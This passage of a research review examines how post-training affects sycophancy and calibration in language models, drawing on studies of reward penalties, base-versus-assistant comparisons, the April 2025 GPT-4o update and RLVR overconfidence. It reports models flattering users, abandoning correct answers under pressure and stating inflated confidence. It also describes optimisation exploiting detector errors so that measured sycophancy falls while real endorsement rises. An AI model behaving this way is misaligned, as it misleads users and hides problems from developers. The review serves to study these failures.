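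Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose one value for all false-belief prompts. This keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate on individual prompts can still rise or fall. They did not test the penalty themselves, but cite an earlier experiment in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024).

Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others. They subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward, chosen so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much between answers as the reward did. Then they chose a chatbot's comments on 300 poems by best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N drafts, with N up to 32. The user said either "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike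 the poem", and GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were. As N grew, the user's opinion influenced the comments more under the ordinary reward and less under the penalised one.

The experiment supports the general idea of penalising sycophancy, but its penalty differs from the correction in the theory. The probe penalised signs of sycophancy whether or not the user was wrong, and a user who dislikes a poem holds no false belief. Papadatos and Freedman also used the new reward only to select among answers, not to train a model. Choosing the best of 32 drafts gives a model far fewer chances to produce answers that the probe misjudges than a long training run would, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

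### Why the agreement detector is the weak point

The theory takes A(y) as given. In practice, a developer needs a detector to determine whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. The first task is fact-checking, and a developer who could do it reliably might reward correct answers instead. The second is difficult because people often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one through what it emphasises or leaves out. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to be noisy, and expect optimisation to exploit its errors.

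The log-odds rule gives a rough idea of the damage those errors could do. Suppose the detector misses one endorsement in ten, so that of the model's original 30% endorsement rate, it catches 27 points and misses 3. The penalty cancels the bonus on the endorsements the detector catches, but the missed ones keep theirs. With β × b = 1, the endorsement rate rises only to 33%. With β × b = 4, it rises to 73%, mostly through endorsements the detector can't recognise. In the second case, a developer who relied on the detector to measure progress would see the rate fall from 27% to 10%.

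Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a sycophancy detector that works without establishing who is right. A language model compares the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance differs. They included this score among many items in a reward derived from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When they fitted the reward to the rankings of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. Because sycophancy was a separate item, they could see the mistake and replace the positive weight with a penalty.

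Gaebler and colleagues then trained three models on the answers that scored highest under the penalised reward. The models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for types of text absent from the training data. Some dependence remained even with large penalties, and Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. If the grader scores the more sycophantic of two answers as the less sycophantic one, a severe penalty can still favour it. The models learned from fixed pools of answers, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning would find and exploit more of those errors.

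Detectors also make the opposite mistake and flag warranted agreement. *One Bias After Another* tried to remove the preference for agreement from its five reward models. It found the direction in a reward model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's suggestion from disagreeing, and deleted that component instead of subtracting a penalty. It measured caving, where the model would have chosen correctly but followed the user's wrong suggestion, and helpful agreement, where the model would have chosen wrongly but followed the user's correct suggestion.

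On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, deleting the direction from a reward model made by the Allen Institute reduced caving only from 55% to 52% but cut helpful agreement from 78% to 20%. On grade-school mathematics, the same model's caving rose from 76% to 89% and its helpful agreement fell from 96% to 28%. For another reward model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, caving on BIG-bench fell from 37% to 16%, but helpful agreement also fell, from 57% to 17%. The same technique worked well against biases about length and hedging. Agreement seems harder to remove because the reward models use much the same internal signal whether the user is right or wrong.

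Experiments on language models also suggest that suppressing sycophancy can reduce justified agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy instead captured agreement in general. With neutral wording, the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time, but suppressing that direction reduced its agreement with correct statements by 30%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer in response to real evidence depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads. The overlap varied between models and tasks, so in some cases it may be possible to suppress the first behaviour without impairing the second.

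*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. The two rates moved together across models and across methods for reducing sycophancy, so a low sycophancy score can mean that a model has also become less responsive to reliable sources. A fair test of an agreement penalty has to include users who are right and check that the model still adopts their positions.

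Even with an accurate detector, optimisation could exploit other faults in the reward. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a penalty on length. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty. A penalty on agreement could also have side effects, especially since agreement correlates with other features of an answer. In advice on personal conflicts, for instance, answers that endorsed a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't.

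Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction to the reward removed a bias or replaced it with another. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough of these measurements to establish that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

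## Whether post-training makes models more sycophantic

In theory, preference training can make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward favours. Researchers have measured its effect on real models since 2022, and two of the earliest studies contradicted each other.

### The dispute over base models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models on questions that began with an invented biography. In one prompt, a language researcher called Alice says her field is making remarkable progress, then asks whether the assistant agrees that most of the field's recent work is on the wrong track. A model that ignores the biographies should side with the user about half the time.

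Perez and colleagues compared models of different sizes after different amounts of RLHF. Larger models sided with the user far more often, but the amount of RLHF made little difference. Large models were strongly sycophantic even without RLHF.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, because a base model has no obvious reason to expect that a character called "Assistant" will agree with Alice. In nostalgebraist's *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time on the questions about language research. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI, reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The only clearly sycophantic models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the models that OpenAI had trained further.

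Readers suggested several explanations for the disagreement. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeable answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability, but switching methods barely changed the results. Adding a phrase that Anthropic's prompts included and nostalgebraist's lacked also made little difference. One reader suspected that Anthropic's "zero RLHF" model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. nostalgebraist had asked Perez about this, and the answer apparently ruled it out, since the reader then called the result "pretty odd".

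The models' training text may explain the difference, because a base model imitates whatever kind of conversation the prompt resembles. Neither company published its data, so outsiders can't check this. Anthropic's result wasn't unique, though. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that Google's large PaLM base models were sycophantic and became more so after instruction tuning.

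Perez and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF within one family of models, which isolates the preference stage but covers only one company's reward. The OpenAI comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning. Both used opinion questions, where an answer that agrees with the user isn't necessarily false.

Repeating these experiments on newer models wouldn't settle whether post-training makes models more sycophantic. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contains many transcripts of AI assistants, and a base model trained on it can learn how those assistants behave. If preference training made the early assistants sycophantic, a later base model could learn sycophancy from this text during pretraining. Preference training might then add little, because the model would already be about as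 sycophantic as the reward favours.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues followed sycophancy through the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. They measured three forms of it:

- Feedback sycophancy is the difference in how positively a model comments on a text when the user claims to like it and when the user claims to dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is the change in a model's accuracy when the user hesitantly suggests an answer.
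- Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, for example by analysing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's, even though the model can name the real author when asked.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) found some degree of sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected the most and GPT-4 the least.

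During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased, but the researchers report no such increase in answer sycophancy. They also used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from a version of Claude 1.3, a method called best-of-N selection. Picking from more drafts reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry. Besides the method, the two experiments differed in their starting models and prompts, which can change whether agreeable answers score highest.

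The researchers also made a second version of the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversations it scored. The drafts this version selected were consistently less sycophantic than those the ordinary version selected, so selection could have reduced sycophancy further.

A further test covered the hardest misconceptions, using 4,096 drafts from a model instructed to be sycophantic. When the ordinary reward model selected the answer from these drafts, it was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

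Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They also argued that training should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly penalized it. That is a fair criticism of the reward model, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the sycophancy worse. Only the increases in feedback sycophancy and mimicry are evidence that this stage made the model less honest.

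### Comparing the stages of open models

Open models let researchers repeat this comparison at every stage. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on three model families. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to citing a source. An opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy.

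| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
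| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The fine-tuned models agreed with users' opinions and flattered users much more than the base models did, but they abandoned fewer correct answers. The largest increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, for Olmo 3 on the opinion test. It came in the final stage, which Yang and colleagues classify as RLVR.

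Yang and colleagues also blame fine-tuning for sycophancy because it uses more data than preference training. They scored the training examples with a signal inside the model that rises when the model agrees with users. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

This argument is weaker than the benchmark results because it equates imitating an example with learning from a comparison between two answers. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on only the preferred answers from its preference data, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO, so the contrast with the rejected answers evidently matters. In Yang and colleagues' own analysis, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy signal than the rejected ones in all three families.

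The two teams also got different results for Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate at which the model dropped correct answers from 12% to 32%, while on SycEval the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The higher starting rate on SycEval doesn't explain the smaller increase, because the increase is also smaller in log-odds, at about 0.14 compared with 1.24.

The difference probably comes from the kind of pressure. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", while some of SycEval's rebuttals include reasons and citations. DPO may have made Olmo 3 much more likely to give in to insistence without reasons, without much changing its response to arguments that already persuaded it.

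The preference data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, so the model can't simply have copied examples of giving in. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic in Blank and colleagues' test. They also trained Olmo 3 on 15 different pairings of models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was, relative to the one that wrote the rejected answers, the more sycophantic Olmo 3 tended to become.

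Tülu 3's original preference data contained answers from a wider pool of models, and an AI judge chose between the answers. DPO on this data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if no rater rewards flattery, depending on which models wrote the answers.

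### Two kinds of giving way

Studies that start from base models disagree partly because some measure whether a model sides with a claim in the prompt, while others measure whether it abandons an answer when someone objects. Yao and colleagues tested both behaviors in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Base models tended to side with a claim in the prompt, but in conversation they mostly kept an answer they had already given when someone objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the researchers compared questions on which the two were equally firm. If the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firm answers almost as readily as shaky ones.

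Post-training can reduce deference to claims in the prompt. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave models prompts containing arguments from three other AI models for a wrong answer. They used only questions that both the base model and its post-trained version answered correctly without pressure. Base models gave way at least as often as their post-trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the most striking case, where the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages, a Qwen base model gave way 92.0% of the time and its post-trained version 37.9%.

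Unlike some other studies, *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models often give in when a user objects. The base version of Gemma 2 9B dropped correct answers 58% of the time and that of Llama 3.1 8B 48%, but that of the much smaller Gemma 2 2B did so only 2% of the time. Differences this large suggest that the base-model scores are unreliable. The released assistants' scores were closer together, at 72–76%, and each was well above its base model's.

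Sun and colleagues then post-trained the Gemma base models themselves. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's sycophancy from 2% to 63%, and DPO lowered it to 56%. The larger model changed little, from 58% to 59% after fine-tuning and 55% after DPO. Neither model became as sycophantic as Google's own version, so something else in Google's post-training probably increased sycophancy.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that turning a base model into an assistant makes it more likely to give in when a user objects. Supervised fine-tuning often has the larger effect, and preference training can add to it, leave it unchanged or partly reverse it, so the experiments don't support blaming the preference stage in general. But most of these models are small, and preference-trained models wrote some of their fine-tuning data.

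### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial developers can use their own users' reactions as a reward, which open models usually lack. OpenAI gave two accounts of what happened when it added such a reward to GPT-4o's training. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive but disingenuous.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the April update. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It suspects that the user ratings amplified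 the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before launch, the updated model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model.

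The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

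A single deployment can show that an update changed a model's behaviour, but not which part of the update caused the change. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs-up reward, which would have been the obvious way to test that reward's effect. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Users in the trial seemed to like a markedly more sycophantic model, at least in the short term, so a developer who trusted their approval had little reason to stop. But if OpenAI's diagnosis is right, another part of the reward had been restraining sycophancy. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against giving users' immediate reactions too much weight than against preference training as a whole.

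### Training models to be warm

Raters could make models more agreeable indirectly, if they reward a friendly style and agreement comes with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it agree more. They took real conversations between people and AI models, had each AI reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content, and fine-tuned five models on the results, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They used no comparisons or reward model, so any effect came from imitating the warmer replies.

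The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract. When the user sounded sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

The gap in error rates was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Only about four of those points seem to come from increased sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user expressed no belief.

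Ibrahim and colleagues used several controls to rule out other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training hadn't broadly damaged their abilities.
- They refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards.
- Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
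- Three models fine-tuned on cold, direct versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better.

The cold models are the most important control because they went through the same fine-tuning on the same conversations. The difference between the warm and cold models must therefore come from how the replies were rewritten. Warmth alone may not explain it, since the researchers acknowledge that the two styles could differ in other ways. For example, a rewriter told to be warm may also soften a correction.

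Asking models to be warm also increased their errors without fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two models received the same instructions in a system prompt. Their errors rose by up to 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. The models had apparently already learned to associate warmth with agreeing with people, perhaps from human writing, where the two often occur together.

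The experiment doesn't show that preference training makes models warm. But if raters favour warmth, a developer could remove every comparison that rewards a false belief and still produce a more sycophantic model.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Some developers report large improvements since 2025. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on the company's own measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports on the model's testing, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. These comparisons are between released models, so they don't show which change in training helped.

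*Syco-bench*, a set of four tests by outsiders, measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position to match the user's, favours an idea because it is the user's own, or plays along with delusions. Models differed substantially on each test, as they did in Meta's user-profile experiments.

Sycophancy has therefore fallen in at least one major family of models, which probably still learn partly from preferences. This is a good reason to doubt that preference training inevitably makes models sycophantic, but it doesn't show that the preference stage has become harmless, because other parts of training may be compensating for it.

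Results for openly available models are less reassuring. The final version of Olmo 3 7B, released in late 2025, still abandoned 68% of its correct answers on SycEval and sided with the user on 93.5% of the opinion questions. It is a small model, so these figures are weak evidence about the best commercial assistants, but developers who build on open models may inherit the problem.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model's replies too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more of these "wet blanket" responses than its predecessor.

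## What post-training does to calibration

Sycophancy appears only when the user has a view the model can agree with, but poor calibration can make any answer misleading. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, users who believe that figure will trust its answers too much.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.125.

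A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) mentions a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence, which gives it an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

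ECE can also improve simply because accuracy rises. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer cuts its ECE from 0.35 to 0.25 if its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Post-training often raises accuracy, so ECE can fall even as overconfidence grows.

The result also depends on what counts as confidence. Besides answer probability and verbalised confidence, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement among samples, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Verbalised confidence matters most for honesty, because it is the only one the user sees. The other two come closer to measuring how sure the model is, and developers can use them to decide which answers to check.

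### How a reward sharpens a model's answers

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models without anyone aiming for it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose that for each question in a set, a model puts 70% probability on the answer it rates most likely, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability from those answers to others would reduce the model's prediction error. If that adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it.

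Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to be calibrated, because the reward depends on which answer the model gives and not on whether its probabilities match the facts. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

Even with a penalty, the effect can be large. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, on a type of question where A is right 70% of the time. The reward favours A, and the difference in reward times the optimisation pressure β is 2. Training then multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, through the same reweighting that amplifies sycophancy. The odds rise from 2.3 to 17, so the model now gives A about 94.5% of the time. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's probability for A, which was calibrated before training, is now almost 25 points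 too high.

This is called sharpening, and it raises the chance that a randomly sampled answer from this model is right from 58% before training to 68% afterwards. Sharpening happens whenever the reward favours the answer that was already more likely, even if raters don't prefer confident language. A good reward usually should favour that answer, because it is right more often.

### Before and after post-training

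The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Confidence tracked accuracy closely in the pretrained model and noticeably less well in the post-trained one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the plot as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But the plot covers one old model and all of post-training at once, so it doesn't show which stage was responsible.

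Nakkiran and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question and measured how well agreement among the answers predicted accuracy. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the fine-tuned version were both better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO.

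That result fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. The theory also requires that a model can roughly predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is often impossible when it has to reason through a problem first. When base models reasoned through mathematics problems step by step, they were miscalibrated, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the samples disagreed with it. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an assistant that reasons would mix the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning.

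Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, focused on errors made with at least 95% confidence, because a filter that checks only doubtful answers would miss them. They tested each stage of Tülu 3 on 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the average per-token probability of the answer. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Tülu 3 stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Accuracy of near-certain answers |
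|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 96% |
| Fine-tuned | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 88% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 87% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that near-certain errors rose almost fourteenfold. But near-certain right answers also nearly quadrupled, so the fall in the accuracy of near-certain answers, from 96% to 87%, is a fairer summary. An accuracy of 87% isn't necessarily too low, because a three-token answer that averages 95% per token has an overall probability of only 86%. Still, the decline across the stages is evidence of growing overconfidence, and no single stage is responsible for it. Fine-tuning quadrupled the near-certain errors, DPO added the largest number, and RLVR, which uses no raters, added another 231.

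The same paper compares five other pairs of base and post-trained models and reports 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors after post-training. Those multiples are less reliable because the results are inconsistent. Accuracy falls after post-training in every family in one set of results but rises in another, and the count for the same Llama base model varies between experiments.

The multiples also depend on the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, near-certain errors rose from 18 to 637 when the post-trained model received questions in its usual chat format, but only to 108 when it received them as plain text to complete. The chat format accounts for about 85% of that increase, compared with roughly two-thirds in Qwen3 8B and half in Mistral 7B, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed parameters. Post-training is still responsible for the format's effect, because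 it taught the model how to respond to that format. But an assistant's overconfidence can partly come from how it behaves in its assistant role, rather than from a permanent loss of information about what it knows.

A more controlled comparison also favours supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same small Qwen model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.785 after DPO. Reinforcement learning and DPO also reduced ECE, but mainly by raising accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning can apparently repair some of the damage from an earlier stage. However, the training data included exercises in judging answers, so ordinary fine-tuning on conversations may help less.

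### The confidence that models state

A model with distorted probabilities could still report its confidence reasonably well when asked. Tian and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, using questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. Most of these models' probabilities were not public, so the researchers sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed instead.

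Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement among samples in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test. On trivia, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 by stated confidence and 0.078 by agreement among samples. Two of the three exceptions were for Claude 1, on science questions and misconceptions. Asking for four possible answers with a probability for each often helped, and cut GPT-4's ECE on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help.

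RLHF therefore left these models with some usable information about their own reliability. But the experiment compares two measures on the same finished models, so it can't rule out that RLHF made stated confidence less reliable. Stated confidence was also poor in absolute terms on the misconceptions test, where a user most needs a warning, and GPT-4's ECE there was 0.350.

Post-trained models may be especially overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of miscalibration in instruction-tuned models, which express significantly more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. Developers can reduce the effect at inference time.

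In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the reward contributes to overconfidence. They first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Fine-tuned models gave a range of scores, while versions also trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

They then tested the reward models directly, using pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models. They attached random confidence scores to the answers, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same answer differed only in the attached score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the answer was the good or the bad one of its original pair. Attaching a high score to the bad answer and a low score to the good one also made the reward models pick the bad answer much more often. Raters'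 mild dislike of hedging could have taught the reward models this preference, although the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

The clearest evidence that this bias reaches the trained model comes from one of the control experiments. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model on prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model's preference could influence the scores. On common-sense questions, the trained model had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.222, close to the 0.225 it would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence barely distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

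Without such prompts, ordinary RLHF did less harm than Leng and colleagues suggest. They write that it worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons, partly because accuracy usually rose. For Mistral 7B, ECE mostly rose slightly. The damage to stated confidence seems to depend on whether the training rewards statements of confidence.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores what remains, and then adjusts the reward:

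adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score. If an answer scores one point above the running average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8.

On common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.173 after ordinary RLHF. Retraining the reward model reduced this to 0.121, and adjusting the reward reduced it to 0.046. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, and scores on general conversation tests barely changed. However, the AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, so the corrections mostly lowered the model's stated confidence overall and did little to make it a better guide to which answers were wrong. Both methods also use raters' approval as a proxy for correctness, so if raters like a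 persuasive falsehood, either method trains the model to state it confidently.

### Whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration

Training a model to agree with false claims might also make it more confident in wrong answers generally. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3 8B by planting wrong answers in the training prompts. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the planted answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. A second reward added up to half a point for words that express certainty. The experiment used no human ratings, so it tests what a deliberately bad reward can do.

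In Sahoo's experiment, sycophancy training barely changed calibration. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, and a control model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers scored 0.099. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against the control). Sahoo acknowledges that the effect is not statistically significant, so "collapse" in the paper's title describes a hypothesis rather than the result.

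The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect. Training lasted only 750 steps, and the original model already tended to correct the planted answers, which suggests that Sahoo's "base model" had already been instruction-tuned. The test questions contained no suggested answers, so the experiment measures whether sycophancy training harms calibration on ordinary questions, not how confident the model is when it agrees with a mistaken user. For now, there is no good evidence that learning to be sycophantic ruins a model's calibration on unrelated questions.

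### Overconfidence without raters

RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, can also make a model more confident, so raters' tastes may not be the main cause of overconfidence. Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the model's average answer probability rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and the probabilities varied less between answers.

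Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE of the answer probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But their overconfidence, which Ma and colleagues measured as the error in only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, although overconfidence remained severe.

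Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found a similar pattern in stated confidence when they trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B with RLVR. On the kind of question used in training, accuracy rose by 23 points and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model had become more confident in general, but the rise in accuracy hid this on the kind of question used in training.

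Ma and colleagues explain the rise in answer probability mathematically. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, a model can get the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, and it gains nothing by keeping some on alternatives. A model that learns to do this on problems it can solve may also do it on problems it can't.

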